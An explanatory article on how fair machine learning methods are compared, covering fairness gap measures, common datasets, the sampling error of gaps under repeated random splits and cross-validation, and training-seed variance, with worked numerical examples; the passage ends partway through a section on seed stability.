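# How fair machine learning methods are compared: repeated random splits, grid-searched baselines and the reproducibility of fairness gains

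## What a fairness comparison consists of

Fair machine learning is the study of whether automated decisions treat demographic groups alike, and how to change the decisions when they don't. The decisions usually come from a classifier, a model that learns from past cases to sort new ones into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will default. A classifier trained only for accuracy may approve one group far more often than another, or reject more of the people in one group who would have repaid. Researchers have proposed several hundred procedures for narrowing such differences. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 publications on the subject, with fewer than ten a year up to 2016 and 46 in 2018.

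Of those 341 publications, 324 include experiments. Typically, a table of results shows that the new method produces a smaller difference between groups than the methods it is compared with, at about the same accuracy. To judge such a table, readers need to know what the numbers measure and how the researchers produced them.

### Three fairness gaps

The main number in the table is a fairness gap, which is the difference between two groups in one of the classifier's rates. A gap of zero means the classifier treats the groups equally by that measure. Suppose a lender tests a classifier on 200 past applicants whose outcomes it knows, 100 from group a and 100 from group b. A confusion matrix for each group counts the four possible results.

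| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positive) | 40 | 18 |
| Would repay, refused (false negative) | 10 | 12 |
| Would default, approved (false positive) | 10 | 7 |
| Would default, refused (true negative) | 40 | 63 |

The classifier is right about 161 of the 200 applicants, an accuracy of 80.5%. Its accuracy is almost equal in the two groups (80% and 81%), but the fairness gaps look quite different. Ŷ = 1 denotes an approval, Y = 1 an applicant who would repay, and A the group.

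Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions, whatever the true outcomes:

Demographic parity gap = |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)| = |50/100 − 25/100| = 0.25

Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced together with equalized odds, looks only at people who deserve the positive decision. It requires equal true positive rates:

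Equal opportunity gap = |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)| = |40/50 − 18/30| = 0.20

Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. Here those are 10/50 = 0.20 and 7/70 = 0.10, a difference of 0.10. The true positive rates differ by 0.20, so the two differences have to be combined if a results table is to report one number. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) takes the larger, 0.20, which is what "equalized odds gap" means from here on. The survey by Hort and colleagues adds them, which gives 0.30, and a related measure, the average odds difference, halves the sum to 0.15. If the differences keep their signs, adding them can also make them cancel, so a classifier would score a perfect zero when one group had a higher true positive rate and an equally lower false positive rate.

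Demographic parity has its own variants. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) measures how far a group's approval rate lies from the overall rate. In the example the overall rate is 37.5%, so this measure is 0.125, half the gap computed above for the same classifier and applicants. Numbers reported under the same name in two papers may therefore not be comparable.

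Choosing a measure also means choosing a definition of fairness. A classifier that made no errors on these 200 people would approve 50 in group a and 30 in group b. Its equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps would be zero, but its demographic parity gap would be 0.20. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups differ in their true outcomes. The demographic parity difference is nevertheless the most common measure in the survey by Hort and colleagues, with 136 papers, compared with about 90 for equal opportunity and about 50 for equalized odds. All three measures are still standard in 2026. *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) and *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) both report them for new methods, and the second paper averages them over 120 prediction tasks.

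### Three kinds of mitigation method

A mitigation method is a procedure meant to shrink a fairness gap. It can change the data (preprocessing), the training (in-processing) or the finished model's outputs (postprocessing). Hort and colleagues count 123 publications with preprocessing methods, 212 with in-processing and 56 with postprocessing, with some publications in more than one category. Most methods build on an ordinary learning algorithm, called the base model, such as logistic regression or gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

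Preprocessing methods change the training data and then train the base model as usual. *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) includes one by Feldman and co-workers, which shifts the values of each attribute until their distribution is the same in every group but leaves the labels unchanged. If incomes are higher in group a, for example, the repair removes that difference, so a model trained on the repaired data can't use income as a stand-in for group membership.

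In-processing changes the training itself. The exponentiated gradient method of Agarwal and colleagues looks for the most accurate classifier whose approval rate in each group lies within a small distance ε of the overall rate. In each round, the base model trains on data that assigns a penalty to each possible decision. The algorithm then checks which fairness limits the resulting model breaks, raises the penalty for breaking them, and trains again. The final classifier is a weighted collection of the models from all rounds, and for each new case the method draws one of them at random and applies it. New work still builds on the method eight years later, including *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026).

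Postprocessing changes how a trained model's scores are turned into decisions, without changing the model itself. The method of Hardt and colleagues gives each group its own threshold. In the loan example, suppose the lender lowers the threshold for group b until it approves 24 of the 30 who would repay and 14 of the 70 who would default. Both groups now have a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20, so the equalized odds gap falls from 0.20 to zero. Accuracy falls from 80.5% to 80%, and a demographic parity gap of 0.12 remains. With real scores, a single threshold per group rarely equalizes both rates, so the method usually has to choose randomly between thresholds. For equal opportunity alone, one threshold per group is enough. The lender must also know each applicant's group when making the decision, which Agarwal's method does not require.

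### The control parameter and the Pareto front

Many mitigation methods have a control parameter, a setting that fixes how much accuracy they give up for fairness. In Feldman's method it is a number λ between 0, which leaves the data unchanged, and 1, which repairs them completely. Friedler and colleagues tried every value in steps of 0.05. In Agarwal's method it is a bound ε, which its designers varied from 0.001 to 0.1. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on mitigation methods, states that in a close relative of that method the difference between two groups will be at most twice the bound. The algorithm enforces the bound on the training data, so the difference can be larger on new data. Postprocessing usually aims for exact equality, but Cruz and Hardt wrote a version that permits a gap r, so it too can reduce the difference between groups without eliminating it.

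Each value of the control parameter gives a classifier with its own accuracy and fairness gap. Plotting accuracy against the gap for these classifiers traces a curve. A table row shows only one point on the curve that represents the method.

Researchers compare curves using the Pareto front, which is the set of models whose accuracy or fairness no other model improves on without being worse on the other measure. Take four models with accuracies of 81%, 80%, 79% and 78% and fairness gaps of 0.15, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.03. The 79% model is not on the front, because the 80% model is more accurate and has a smaller gap. The other three are on the front, and the choice among them depends on how much accuracy a user would trade for a smaller gap. Cruz and Hardt plotted 1,000 models this way, 50 versions of each of 20 combinations of base model and mitigation method.

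On all the datasets that Agarwal and colleagues tried, error rates varied much less along these curves than fairness gaps did. A small difference in accuracy in a results table can therefore accompany a large difference in the fairness gap, and two methods with about the same accuracy but different gaps may just be at different points on similar curves.

### The usual datasets

Most comparisons draw on a handful of public datasets, the largest of which is more than ten thousand times the size of the smallest. The last column gives the share of the 324 experimental papers in Hort and colleagues' survey that use each dataset.

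| Dataset | Rows | What the classifier predicts | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci | 118 | Whether a firefighter gets a promotion | 1% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Whether a borrower is a good credit risk | 30% |
| COMPAS | about 6,000 | Whether a defendant is rearrested within two years | 51% |
| Adult | about 49,000 | Whether a person earns more than $50,000 | 77% |
| ACSIncome | about 1.6 million | Whether a person earns more than $50,000 | 1% (with its sister datasets) |

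Ricci comes from a US Supreme Court case about a promotion exam. COMPAS is named after a commercial risk score for defendants and covers people who were scored with it in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Adult is an extract from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built ACSIncome from a newer and much larger census survey to replace Adult. The survey of papers ended in July 2022, less than a year after ACSIncome's release, so the 1% figure is weak evidence of how widely ACSIncome is used today.

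The popular datasets have known faults. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) point out that nobody can recover a borrower's sex from German Credit, because one code covers both single men and women who are married, divorced or separated. Many papers still report a gap between the sexes on it. In Adult, the problem is the $50,000 income threshold, which according to Ding and colleagues stood at the 88th percentile of income among Black Americans and the 89th among women in 1994. The true positive rates of those groups are therefore calculated from few people.

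The row counts also vary more than the table suggests. COMPAS has 6,167 people in the version used by Friedler and colleagues and 7,918 in the one used by Agarwal and colleagues. The full Adult dataset has 48,842 rows, but the survey *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a version with 45,222, and Friedler's group started from the 32,561 rows in Adult's training file.

### A typical experiment in order

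In *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe a typical comparison procedure step by step. They compared more than twenty methods on ten datasets. To measure fairness, they check whether a score of, say, 0.7 means the same likelihood in every group, and report the error for the worst-served group. This measure differs from the three gaps above, but the procedure would be the same for any of them.

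Researchers first prepare the data by choosing which rows and columns to keep, turning categories such as occupation into numbers, and defining the groups. Hsu's team merged the smallest racial groups in the census data and kept only twelve western states, which left 214,054 training rows for ACSIncome.

A random draw then assigns 60% of the rows to training, 20% to validation and 20% to testing. For German Credit, that means 600, 200 and 200 people. The smallest of its three groups had 87 members in the training part, a third of them with the positive outcome, so one would expect about 29 in the test part, about ten of them positive. Classifying one of those ten differently would change the group's true positive rate by about ten percentage points. In COMPAS, the smallest of the six groups had six people in the training part.

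The third step is tuning the hyperparameters, which are the settings the researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate or the depth of the trees. Grid search trains a model at every combination of listed values and keeps the one that scores best on the validation data. Hsu and colleagues refer to "a fixed grid", but they tried 20 combinations per method, while their list for XGBoost, a popular form of gradient boosting, allows 5,832. A full search would have taken much more computation, and sampling from the list is common, but it means the choice of settings depends partly on chance.

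Using the best settings, they train the base model on the training data, apply the mitigation method, and measure accuracy and fairness on the test data, which should not have been used before this step. They run the whole sequence three times and report the mean and standard deviation. If the three runs gave fairness gaps of 0.04, 0.07 and 0.10, they would report 0.07 ± 0.03.

Other papers use different setups. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) uses an 80/20 split and ten runs, and lists the control parameter values it tried for each method. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) and *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) both use twenty runs on 70/30 splits, and the latter calls that split common practice in its field. Older papers often omit these details. Of the 324 papers in the survey by Hort and colleagues, 143 state their number of runs, most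 often ten (54 papers) or five (42). Only 36 mention a validation set, though this count excludes splits used only to tune the base model.

### The question behind the table

Suppose a table reports a gap of 0.09 for the baseline, the method that the new one has to beat, and 0.06 for the new method, at equal accuracy. A reader wants to know whether the new method would again show the smaller gap on other people from the same population, and whether the method itself is the reason for the difference. Four other things could explain it.

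Researchers choose how to prepare the data, including which rows to drop and how to define the groups. Tuning also depends mostly on their choices: which settings to try, for which methods, and what counts as best. The seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator. In training, it can determine a neural network's initial weights and the order in which the model sees the data, so different seeds produce different models from the same rows. The split is usually random too, and it determines who is in the test set. Friedler and colleagues ran each method on ten random splits and found "surprising variability" in the fairness measures from one split to the next.

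## Random splits: why one is not enough and what averaging does

Sampling error explains part of the variability that Friedler and colleagues saw. A fairness gap is the difference between two rates, each calculated from the test rows of one group. Researchers who know how many rows each group has can estimate, before training any model, how far the measured gap is likely to be from its true value.

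### The standard error of a gap

Take the equal opportunity gap. Suppose the test set contains n₁ people from group 1 who deserve the positive decision, and the classifier would approve a share p₁ of all such people in the population. The number it approves in the test set then behaves like the number of heads in n₁ tosses of a biased coin, so the approved share has a variance of p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁. The same goes for group 0. Because the groups consist of different people, the errors in the two shares are independent and their variances add. The square root of the sum is the standard error (SE), the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one:

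SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ )

The n in this formula is much smaller than the group's size in the test set, because it counts only people with a positive label. In German Credit, the usual reading of the faulty sex code gives 310 women and 690 men. Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022), in *Through the Data Management Lens*, put the share with good credit at 65% of the women and 71% of the men. A random test set of 200 rows therefore holds about 62 women and 138 men, of whom about 40 women and 98 men have good credit. With 40 and 100 as round numbers, and a true positive rate of 0.9 in both groups:

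SE = √(0.9 × 0.1/40 + 0.9 × 0.1/100) = √0.00315 ≈ 0.056

The standard error is 5.6 percentage points, and most of it comes from the 40 women. Even with a million men in the test set, it would fall only to 4.7 points. The precision of a gap depends mainly on the number of deserving people in the smaller group.

ACSIncome has about 1,600 times as many rows as German Credit. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the row count, so with the same mix of groups and labels, it would be 40 times smaller on ACSIncome, or 0.14 points. A measured gap of 3 points would be about twenty standard errors from zero on ACSIncome and about half a standard error on German Credit.

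### Why absolute gaps come out too large

The standard error describes the signed gap. If a classifier has no true gap, the measured gap will favor women on some test sets and men on others, and these errors will average out to zero. But results tables usually show the absolute gap, so errors in either direction count as unfairness and can't cancel. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, their average absolute size is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard error. A classifier with no true gap would therefore show an average absolute gap of about 4.5 points on a 200-row German Credit test set, and a gap of more than 10 points on about one test set in fourteen.

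The table gives the same calculation for other test sets, again at a true positive rate of 0.9. The Adult row uses an assumed share of one-third women and the shares of high earners that Islam and colleagues report, 11% of women and 32% of men. For the ACSIncome row, the mix is assumed to be the same as in German Credit.

| Test set | Women and men with a positive label | Standard error | Average absolute gap if the true gap is zero |
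|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, 200 rows | 40 and 100 | 5.6 points | 4.5 points |
| German Credit, 333 rows | 67 and 163 | 4.4 points | 3.5 points |
| Adult, 10,000 rows | 370 and 2,150 | 1.7 points | 1.3 points |
| ACSIncome, 320,000 rows | 64,000 and 160,000 | 0.14 points | 0.11 points |

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) studied this upward bias in comparisons among many groups. Their proof partly relies on Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of an absolute value is at least as large as the absolute value of the average. They also simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into 5 to 150 groups and measured disparity in six common ways, such as the highest rate minus the lowest. All six overstated the true disparity, and the error grew as the groups got smaller.

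The bias distorts comparisons between rows of a results table because it is largest where the true gap is smallest. With the 5.6-point standard error from German Credit, a true gap of 10 points shows up as 10.2 on average, a true gap of 5 as 6.1, and a true gap of zero as 4.5. A mitigation method that eliminates a true gap of 5 points would therefore seem to reduce it only from 6.1 to 4.5.

The bias can also create an apparent gain, because the standard error depends on the true positive rate. In the German Credit results of Islam and colleagues, ordinary logistic regression has a true positive rate of 0.86 and an equal opportunity gap of 6 points. With a preprocessing method by Kamiran and Calders, which resamples the training data until group and label are unrelated, the true positive rate is 0.98 and the gap is 3 points. The test parts had 300 rows, and at that size two classifiers with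 those true positive rates and no true gap would show average gaps of about 4.2 and 1.7 points. The preprocessing may well have removed some real unfairness, but most of the 3-point improvement could have appeared even if it had removed none.

A large dataset helps only if the groups in it are large too. Lum and colleagues trained a gradient boosting model on 70% of Adult and tested it on the rest. American Indians and Eskimos made up 0.9% of the test set, or about 130 people, and people over 85 made up 0.1%, or about 15. The usual confidence intervals for differences in true positive rates by race and by age excluded zero, but after a correction for sampling error, they included it.

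### What changes from one split to the next

A single split gives a researcher only one draw from this distribution, so they can't see how much the result varies between splits. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) used 20 random splits of COMPAS and Adult, with two thirds of the rows for training, and checked on each split whether the difference in positive decisions for a given subgroup exceeded a fixed threshold. For one small group, about half of the splits showed a violation. A test that took the group's size into account gave the same answer on all 20.

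A new split puts different people in the test set, which is the sampling error calculated above. It also puts different people in the training set, so training produces a different model, whose true gap may be larger or smaller. And if one seed controls the whole script, as it often does, a new seed also changes the random part of the training run, such as a neural network's initial weights. The variances from these sources roughly add up:

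variance of the measured gap ≈ sampling variance + variance due to the training rows + variance due to the training run

For logistic regression solved to convergence, the last term is practically zero. For a neural network it isn't.

To measure each part, researchers have to hold the others fixed. In *Robustness of Fairness*, Kamp, Li Zhao and Kutty isolated the effect of the test rows. They trained logistic regression once on 5,000 people from COMPAS and set aside 1,150 others. They then tested that same model on 800 bootstrap samples of the others, each made by picking a person at random 1,150 times, with repeats allowed. The standard deviation across samples was about 1.5 points for accuracy, which is almost exactly what the coin-toss formula predicts, and 4.5 points for the equal opportunity gap.

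They repeated the experiment on the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of German Credit, comparing people aged 25 or younger with everyone else. With 400 people set aside for testing, the standard deviations were 2.1 points for accuracy and 5.9 for the gap. The gap varies more because it depends on a few dozen people in the smaller group, whereas accuracy is calculated from every test row. A table can therefore show stable accuracy alongside gaps that vary widely.

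Kamp and colleagues also report that postprocessing for equal opportunity made the gap less variable on COMPAS. The average gap fell from 21.7 to 3.5 points and its standard deviation from 4.5 to 2.5. The smaller spread may only result from taking absolute values. If signed gaps vary around zero with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, their absolute values average about 3.5 points with a standard deviation of 2.6, which is close to the reported results. On this reading, postprocessing removed the gap on the held-out people and left noise of about the same size as before.

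Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, tested in two ways how fairness results depend on the sample. In the first, they drew 1,000 rows, trained a new model on them and measured its fairness, repeating this 10,000 times. In the second, they trained one model per dataset and redrew only the 1,000 rows used to measure its fairness. They concluded that fairness results are fragile to both the training sample and the measurement sample.

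### What the average over splits estimates

The usual remedy is to repeat the experiment on several random splits and report the mean. Ten splits produce ten different models, so the mean does not describe any single model. Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, distinguishes the training algorithm, which turns a dataset into a model, from each model it produces. The mean over splits estimates how well the algorithm performs on average when it learns from part of this dataset. Equivalently, it estimates the performance of a decision rule that picks one of the ten models at random for each new case.

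This is the right quantity for a paper that proposes a mitigation method, since the paper's claim is about the method. Someone judging a model already in use, such as a bank that wants to know whether its own credit model is fair, should instead keep that model fixed and find more test data.

Averaging reduces the sampling error, but only up to a point. Fava proves a formula for how the variance depends on the number of splits, M, and the share of the data used for testing, π. Compared with a procedure that tests on every row equally often, the variance is larger by a factor of

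(1/π + M − 1) / M

Each test set holds a fifth of the data, so π is 0.2. German Credit has 1,000 people, including about 200 women and 500 men with good credit. If all 1,000 were used as test data, the standard error of the gap would be 2.5 points at a true positive rate of 0.9. The other rows follow from the formula.

| Procedure on German Credit | Variance factor | Standard error of the mean signed gap |
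|---|---|---|
| One split | 5 | 5.6 points |
| Three splits | 2.33 | 3.8 points |
| Ten splits | 1.4 | 3.0 points |
| One hundred splits | 1.04 | 2.6 points |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 1 | 2.5 points |

The first ten splits bring most of the reduction in error. Further splits hardly reduce it, because they reshuffle the same 1,000 people and add no information about anyone else. A common shortcut, dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of splits, would give an error of 1.8 points for ten splits and 0.6 for a hundred. These estimates are far too low because the splits share most of their rows. Fava's formula holds for large datasets and for algorithms whose models stabilize as the data grow, so it is only a rough guide for 1,000 rows.

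Averaging doesn't remove the upward bias either. If a fair classifier's expected absolute gap on one split is 4.5 points, the mean of ten absolute gaps will also be about 4.5. A researcher could instead average the signed gaps and take the absolute value of the result, which on German Credit would lower the expected result for a fair classifier to about 2.4 points. But this can hide real unfairness. If a method produces models that favor men by 10 points on half of the splits and women by 10 points on the other half, the mean signed gap is zero, although every model treats one group much worse. It seems best to report both averages.

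Papers also report the standard deviation, because a lender who adopts a method will train and use one model, not the average of ten. If two methods both have a mean gap of 5 points, the lender should prefer the one whose models all lie close to 5 over the one that sometimes produces a gap of 15. But the standard deviation over splits also includes the sampling error of the test sets. On German Credit, a method that produced the same model every time would still show a standard deviation of roughly 5 points, whereas on ACSIncome the same figure would mean that the models really differ.

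The standard deviation is itself an estimate, and a poor one with few runs. For normally distributed results from M splits, its relative error is about 1/√(2(M − 1)), which is 24% with ten splits and 50% with three. So when a table based on three runs shows ± 0.02 for one method and ± 0.04 for another, chance could easily explain the difference. Even ten runs can be far too few, and Cooper and colleagues needed a very large number on German Credit.

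### Random splits, folds, bootstrap samples and official splits

Repeated random splits are easy to run, and the researcher can choose how many to use and how large to make the test sets. However, they use the data unevenly. With ten splits that each put 20% of the data in the test set, each person has an 11% chance of never appearing in a test set (0.8¹⁰), while others appear in four or five.

In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into k equal parts, or folds, and trains k models, each time leaving out a different fold for testing. Every row serves as test data exactly once, which is why the variance factor is 1. With ten folds, each model trains on 90% of the rows. The researcher can repeat the procedure with new folds so the result depends less on any one division.

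In five-fold cross-validation, one can calculate the fairness gap in each fold and average the five results, or pool the predictions from all folds and calculate a single gap. Fava treats both as legitimate estimators. For a fair classifier on German Credit, the average of the five absolute gaps would be about 4.5 points, while the gap from the pooled predictions would be about 2.0. If a paper reports only "five-fold cross-validation", readers can't tell which method it used, and the difference between the two is larger than many published gains.

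The bootstrap, as Kamp and colleagues use it, requires no retraining. It therefore takes little compute and is well suited to judging one finished model, but it does not measure how the gap would change with other training data. A bootstrap sample also contains sampling error twice, once from the random draw of the original test set and again from the resampling, so the variance of each group's rate is nearly double. This does little harm to a signed gap, because the errors still cancel on average, but it worsens the upward bias of absolute or squared differences.

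Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups for which a classifier performed equally well, so the true variance between groups was zero. They then calculated 95% bootstrap intervals for that variance, which should contain the true value about 95 times in 100. In 1,000 simulations, neither the ordinary intervals nor those that subtracted only the sampling error of the original data ever contained zero. Intervals that subtracted both layers of error contained it more than 99% of the time.

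Some datasets come with an official split. Adult, for example, has 32,561 training rows and 16,281 test rows. If everyone uses this split, readers can compare numbers from different papers, because all the models are tested on the same cases. But the split is a single draw. If the test set happens to contain women whose incomes are unusually easy to predict, this will affect every paper's results, so agreement among ten papers will not amount to ten independent confirmations. Running a model with ten seeds on the official split only shows how much the results vary with randomness in training. After years of comparing methods on the same 16,281 people, researchers may also favor the methods that happen to work well on those people.

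### The ten splits of Friedler and colleagues

Friedler and colleagues wanted to compare mitigation methods under identical conditions, which earlier papers had rarely done. They used five datasets: Ricci, German Credit, Adult, the usual version of COMPAS, and a version of COMPAS with 4,010 people, used to predict rearrest for a violent crime. For Adult, they re-split the training file, which held 30,162 people after they dropped incomplete rows. They split each dataset at random ten times, with two thirds of the rows for training and one third for testing, and gave every method the same ten splits.

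Besides Feldman's preprocessing method, they tested three methods that change training. Calders and Verwer's method trains a separate naive Bayes model, a simple probabilistic classifier, for each group, then adjusts the probabilities step by step until the approval rates are closer. Kamishima's method adds an unfairness penalty to the quantity that logistic regression minimizes. Zafar's method limits the covariance between group membership and the classifier's output. The baselines were logistic regression, naive Bayes, decision trees and support vector machines, which separate the classes by the widest possible margin. The researchers also ran versions of the mitigation methods with the control parameter tuned for accuracy or for fairness.

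Their main fairness measure was disparate impact, the approval rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the advantaged group. A value of 1 means equal rates. In the earlier loan example, with approval rates of 25% and 50%, disparate impact would be 0.5.

No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on all five datasets. A single method's results also varied a great deal over its ten splits. For Adult, the researchers plotted a rectangle for each method, centered on its mean accuracy and mean disparate impact, with sides equal to the standard deviations. They did not list the values. When the groups were men and women, Zafar's method seemed to offer perhaps the best balance of fairness and accuracy, but its disparate impact varied so much that they had doubts about recommending it. The method's spread was much larger when they combined race and sex into smaller groups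 than when they used either attribute alone.

They concluded that a single split is not enough and advised researchers to report results over "a moderate number of randomized training-test splits". The arithmetic above supports this advice. They also suggested that fairness interventions "might be more brittle than previously thought", but the evidence for this is weaker. Each new split changed both the training and test rows, so the experiment can't separate instability in the method from noise in the measurement. The Ricci test set, a third of the data, has 39 people. Even if they were divided evenly between two groups, one changed decision would move a group's approval rate by about 5 points.

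Disparate impact adds a difficulty because it is a ratio, and the standard error of a ratio grows with the ratio. Suppose a test set has 3,300 women and 6,700 men, about as many as a third of the Adult data. If an ordinary classifier approves 8% of the women and 26% of the men, its disparate impact is 0.31, with a standard error of 0.02. If a mitigated classifier approves 20% of both, its disparate impact is 1, with a standard error of 0.04. A successful mitigation method will therefore look about twice as unstable as the baseline when measured by disparate impact, even if its training is stable. The standard error of the plain difference in approval rates rises only from 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points.

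### The contrary result of Islam and colleagues

Islam and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. Their study covers 13 approaches to fair classification in 18 variants. In a stability test in the appendix, they ran each approach ten times on Adult, training on a random two thirds of the data and testing on the rest. Most approaches showed low variance in both accuracy and fairness, with very few outliers. Variance was sometimes slightly higher for measures that an approach didn't target. They report similar results on the other datasets, COMPAS and German Credit.

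Dataset size can't explain the disagreement, because both teams' stability plots come from the Adult dataset, with ten splits in the same proportions. Friedler's team had only the training file, while Islam's team trained on up to 36,000 rows in a related experiment and so must have used most of the full dataset. If Islam's team had about 50% more rows, its standard errors would have been about a fifth smaller, which is too small a difference to explain why one team found surprising variability and the other found low variance.

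The way the two teams measured fairness explains more. Both looked at disparate impact, but Islam's team replaced any ratio above 1 with its inverse, so 0.8 and 1.25 both count as 0.8. They also reported true positive rate gaps without their signs. When a method's results scatter around perfect fairness, ignoring which group is favored reduces the standard deviation by about 40%. Islam's team compared men and women, while Friedler's team also compared racial groups. White people make up 86% of Adult's test rows in the split used by Lum and colleagues, so the approval rate for everyone else is calculated from far fewer people.

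Some fairness measures vary less between samples than others. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) tested classifiers that predict people's occupations. With samples of 10,000 and 20,000 people, the true positive rate gap between men and women for surgeons changed sign from one sample to the next. In the smallest samples, the classifier labeled only 41 people in the test set as surgeons. The gap in how often it predicted each occupation for men and for women was more stable, and the study recommends this simpler measure for small datasets. This makes statistical sense, but it means choosing demographic parity over equal opportunity because demographic parity is easier to measure.

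The methods and their settings may also have played a part. Both teams tested Feldman's and Zafar's methods, but they set up Feldman's differently. Islam's team always used it at full repair and combined it with logistic regression in the main experiments. Friedler's team also tried versions that searched for the best degree of repair, and they paired the method with several base models. If the search picks a different value on each split, the results will fall at different points on the trade-off curve. Some base models, such as decision trees, also change more than logistic regression does when a few training rows change. The developers of FairPrep, a toolkit for fairness experiments, argued instead that untuned baseline models had caused much of the spread.

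Finally, the two teams never defined what they meant by high and low variance. On German Credit, a third of the data contains about 67 women and 163 men with good credit. For a classifier with a true positive rate of 0.86, like the logistic regression in the study by Islam's team, the choice of test rows alone would make the absolute equal opportunity gap vary from split to split by about 2.5 points if the true gap is near zero, and by about 4 points if it is well above zero. That spread is large enough to change the order of many classifiers in the study, even though it looks small on a scale from 0 to 1. On German Credit, 19 of the study's 22 classifiers have a gap of 8 points or less, and many of them differ by only 2 or 3 points.

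## Random seeds in training, and what fixing them does and does not control

Even on a single split, two researchers who train the same neural network with the same hyperparameters will usually measure different fairness gaps. This training variance comes from the random choices in each training run.

### What a seed sets

A random number generator is a formula that starts from a number called the seed and turns each number into the next. The output looks random, but the seed determines the whole sequence. A training program uses this sequence at several points. It first gives small random values to the weights, the numbers that training will adjust. At the start of every epoch, which is one pass through the training data, it shuffles the rows and divides them into small batches. The weights change after each batch, so the order of the rows affects the result. Many networks also use dropout,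 which switches off randomly chosen connections at each step so that the network doesn't depend on a few of them. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list random changes to the training examples, such as flipping an image, as another source of randomness.

*Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) repeats experiments on two small datasets with five seeds. Each seed fixes both the split and the initial weights, so readers can't tell how much of the standard deviation comes from training.

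For some procedures the seed hardly matters. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) applies a postprocessing method to an early warning system and repeats the whole procedure with 20 seeds. With groups defined by gender or residency, every rate was the same in all 20 runs. With age groups, the results changed only for the smallest group, 778 people of unknown age, whose false positive rate varied by half a percentage point.

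### Why the same seed can give different models

Computers round after every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the sum. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor divides a long sum among many parallel threads and may add their results in whatever order they finish, which varies from run to run and is not controlled by any seed. In one test by Summers and Dinneen, this variation changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%. Researchers can switch to deterministic versions of the operations, but this reduces speed by roughly 15%.

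Such tiny differences matter because training amplifies them. Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer image classifier twice under identical conditions, except that they changed one initial weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three epochs, one model was 31% accurate and the other 41%. Both ended at about 90%. Over 100 runs with such a change, however, pairs of models disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, compared with 10.7% when all the random choices varied.

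Disagreements on this scale barely affect accuracy, because most of them cancel. If two models disagree on a share d of n test cases, and each disagreement is equally likely to favor either model, the accuracy of each varies with a standard deviation of about √(d/2n). For a tenth of 10,000 images that is 0.22 percentage points, and Summers and Dinneen measured 0.21 to 0.26. In a fairness gap, fewer cases are available to cancel. With 40 women and 100 men who have good credit, as in a 200-row test set from German Credit:

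SD = √(d/2n₁ + d/2n₀) = √(0.1/80 + 0.1/200) ≈ 0.042

Retraining would move the measured equal opportunity gap by about 4 points, even if every model had the same true gap. Simple models on tabular data may disagree less often when retrained. At 2% disagreement, the standard deviation of the measured gap would be 1.9 points.

The same tiny change to a weight did not alter linear models' test predictions at all, but even a network with a single hidden layer was unstable. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis on randomness in machine learning, therefore treats a training run as producing one of many possible models. Qian and colleagues have measured how much fairness varies between runs with the same seed.

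Once training is over, rounding in the arithmetic has little effect on a model's decisions. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept finished models fixed and changed only the arithmetic that computes their scores. Switching to a faster, less precise multiplication method changed 41 of a 4-billion-parameter language model's 204,204 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another. None of the planned fairness tests gave a different result. Compressing the models changed many more decisions, but compression can also round the weights, which alters the model itself.

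### Why a repeatable result may be unrepresentative

A fixed seed helps others check a result and find errors in the code, but it produces only one of the models the procedure could have produced. Suppose a method's fairness gap averages 6 points, with a standard deviation of 2 points over seeds. A researcher who tries ten seeds and reports the smallest gap will report about 2.9 points on average, and anyone who runs the code with that seed will get the same number.

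Williams and Schuler (2026), in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*, describe the same problem in a clinical trial. A statistician finds no effect of a drug, sets a new seed, runs the analysis again and submits the significant result. They call this a form of p-hacking, the practice of repeating an analysis until it gives a significant result. They also define how stable a learning algorithm should be. For every test case x, the predictions from two random seeds s and s′ should differ by ε or more with a probability of at most δ:

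P(|f_s(x) − f_s′(x)| ≥ ε) ≤ δ

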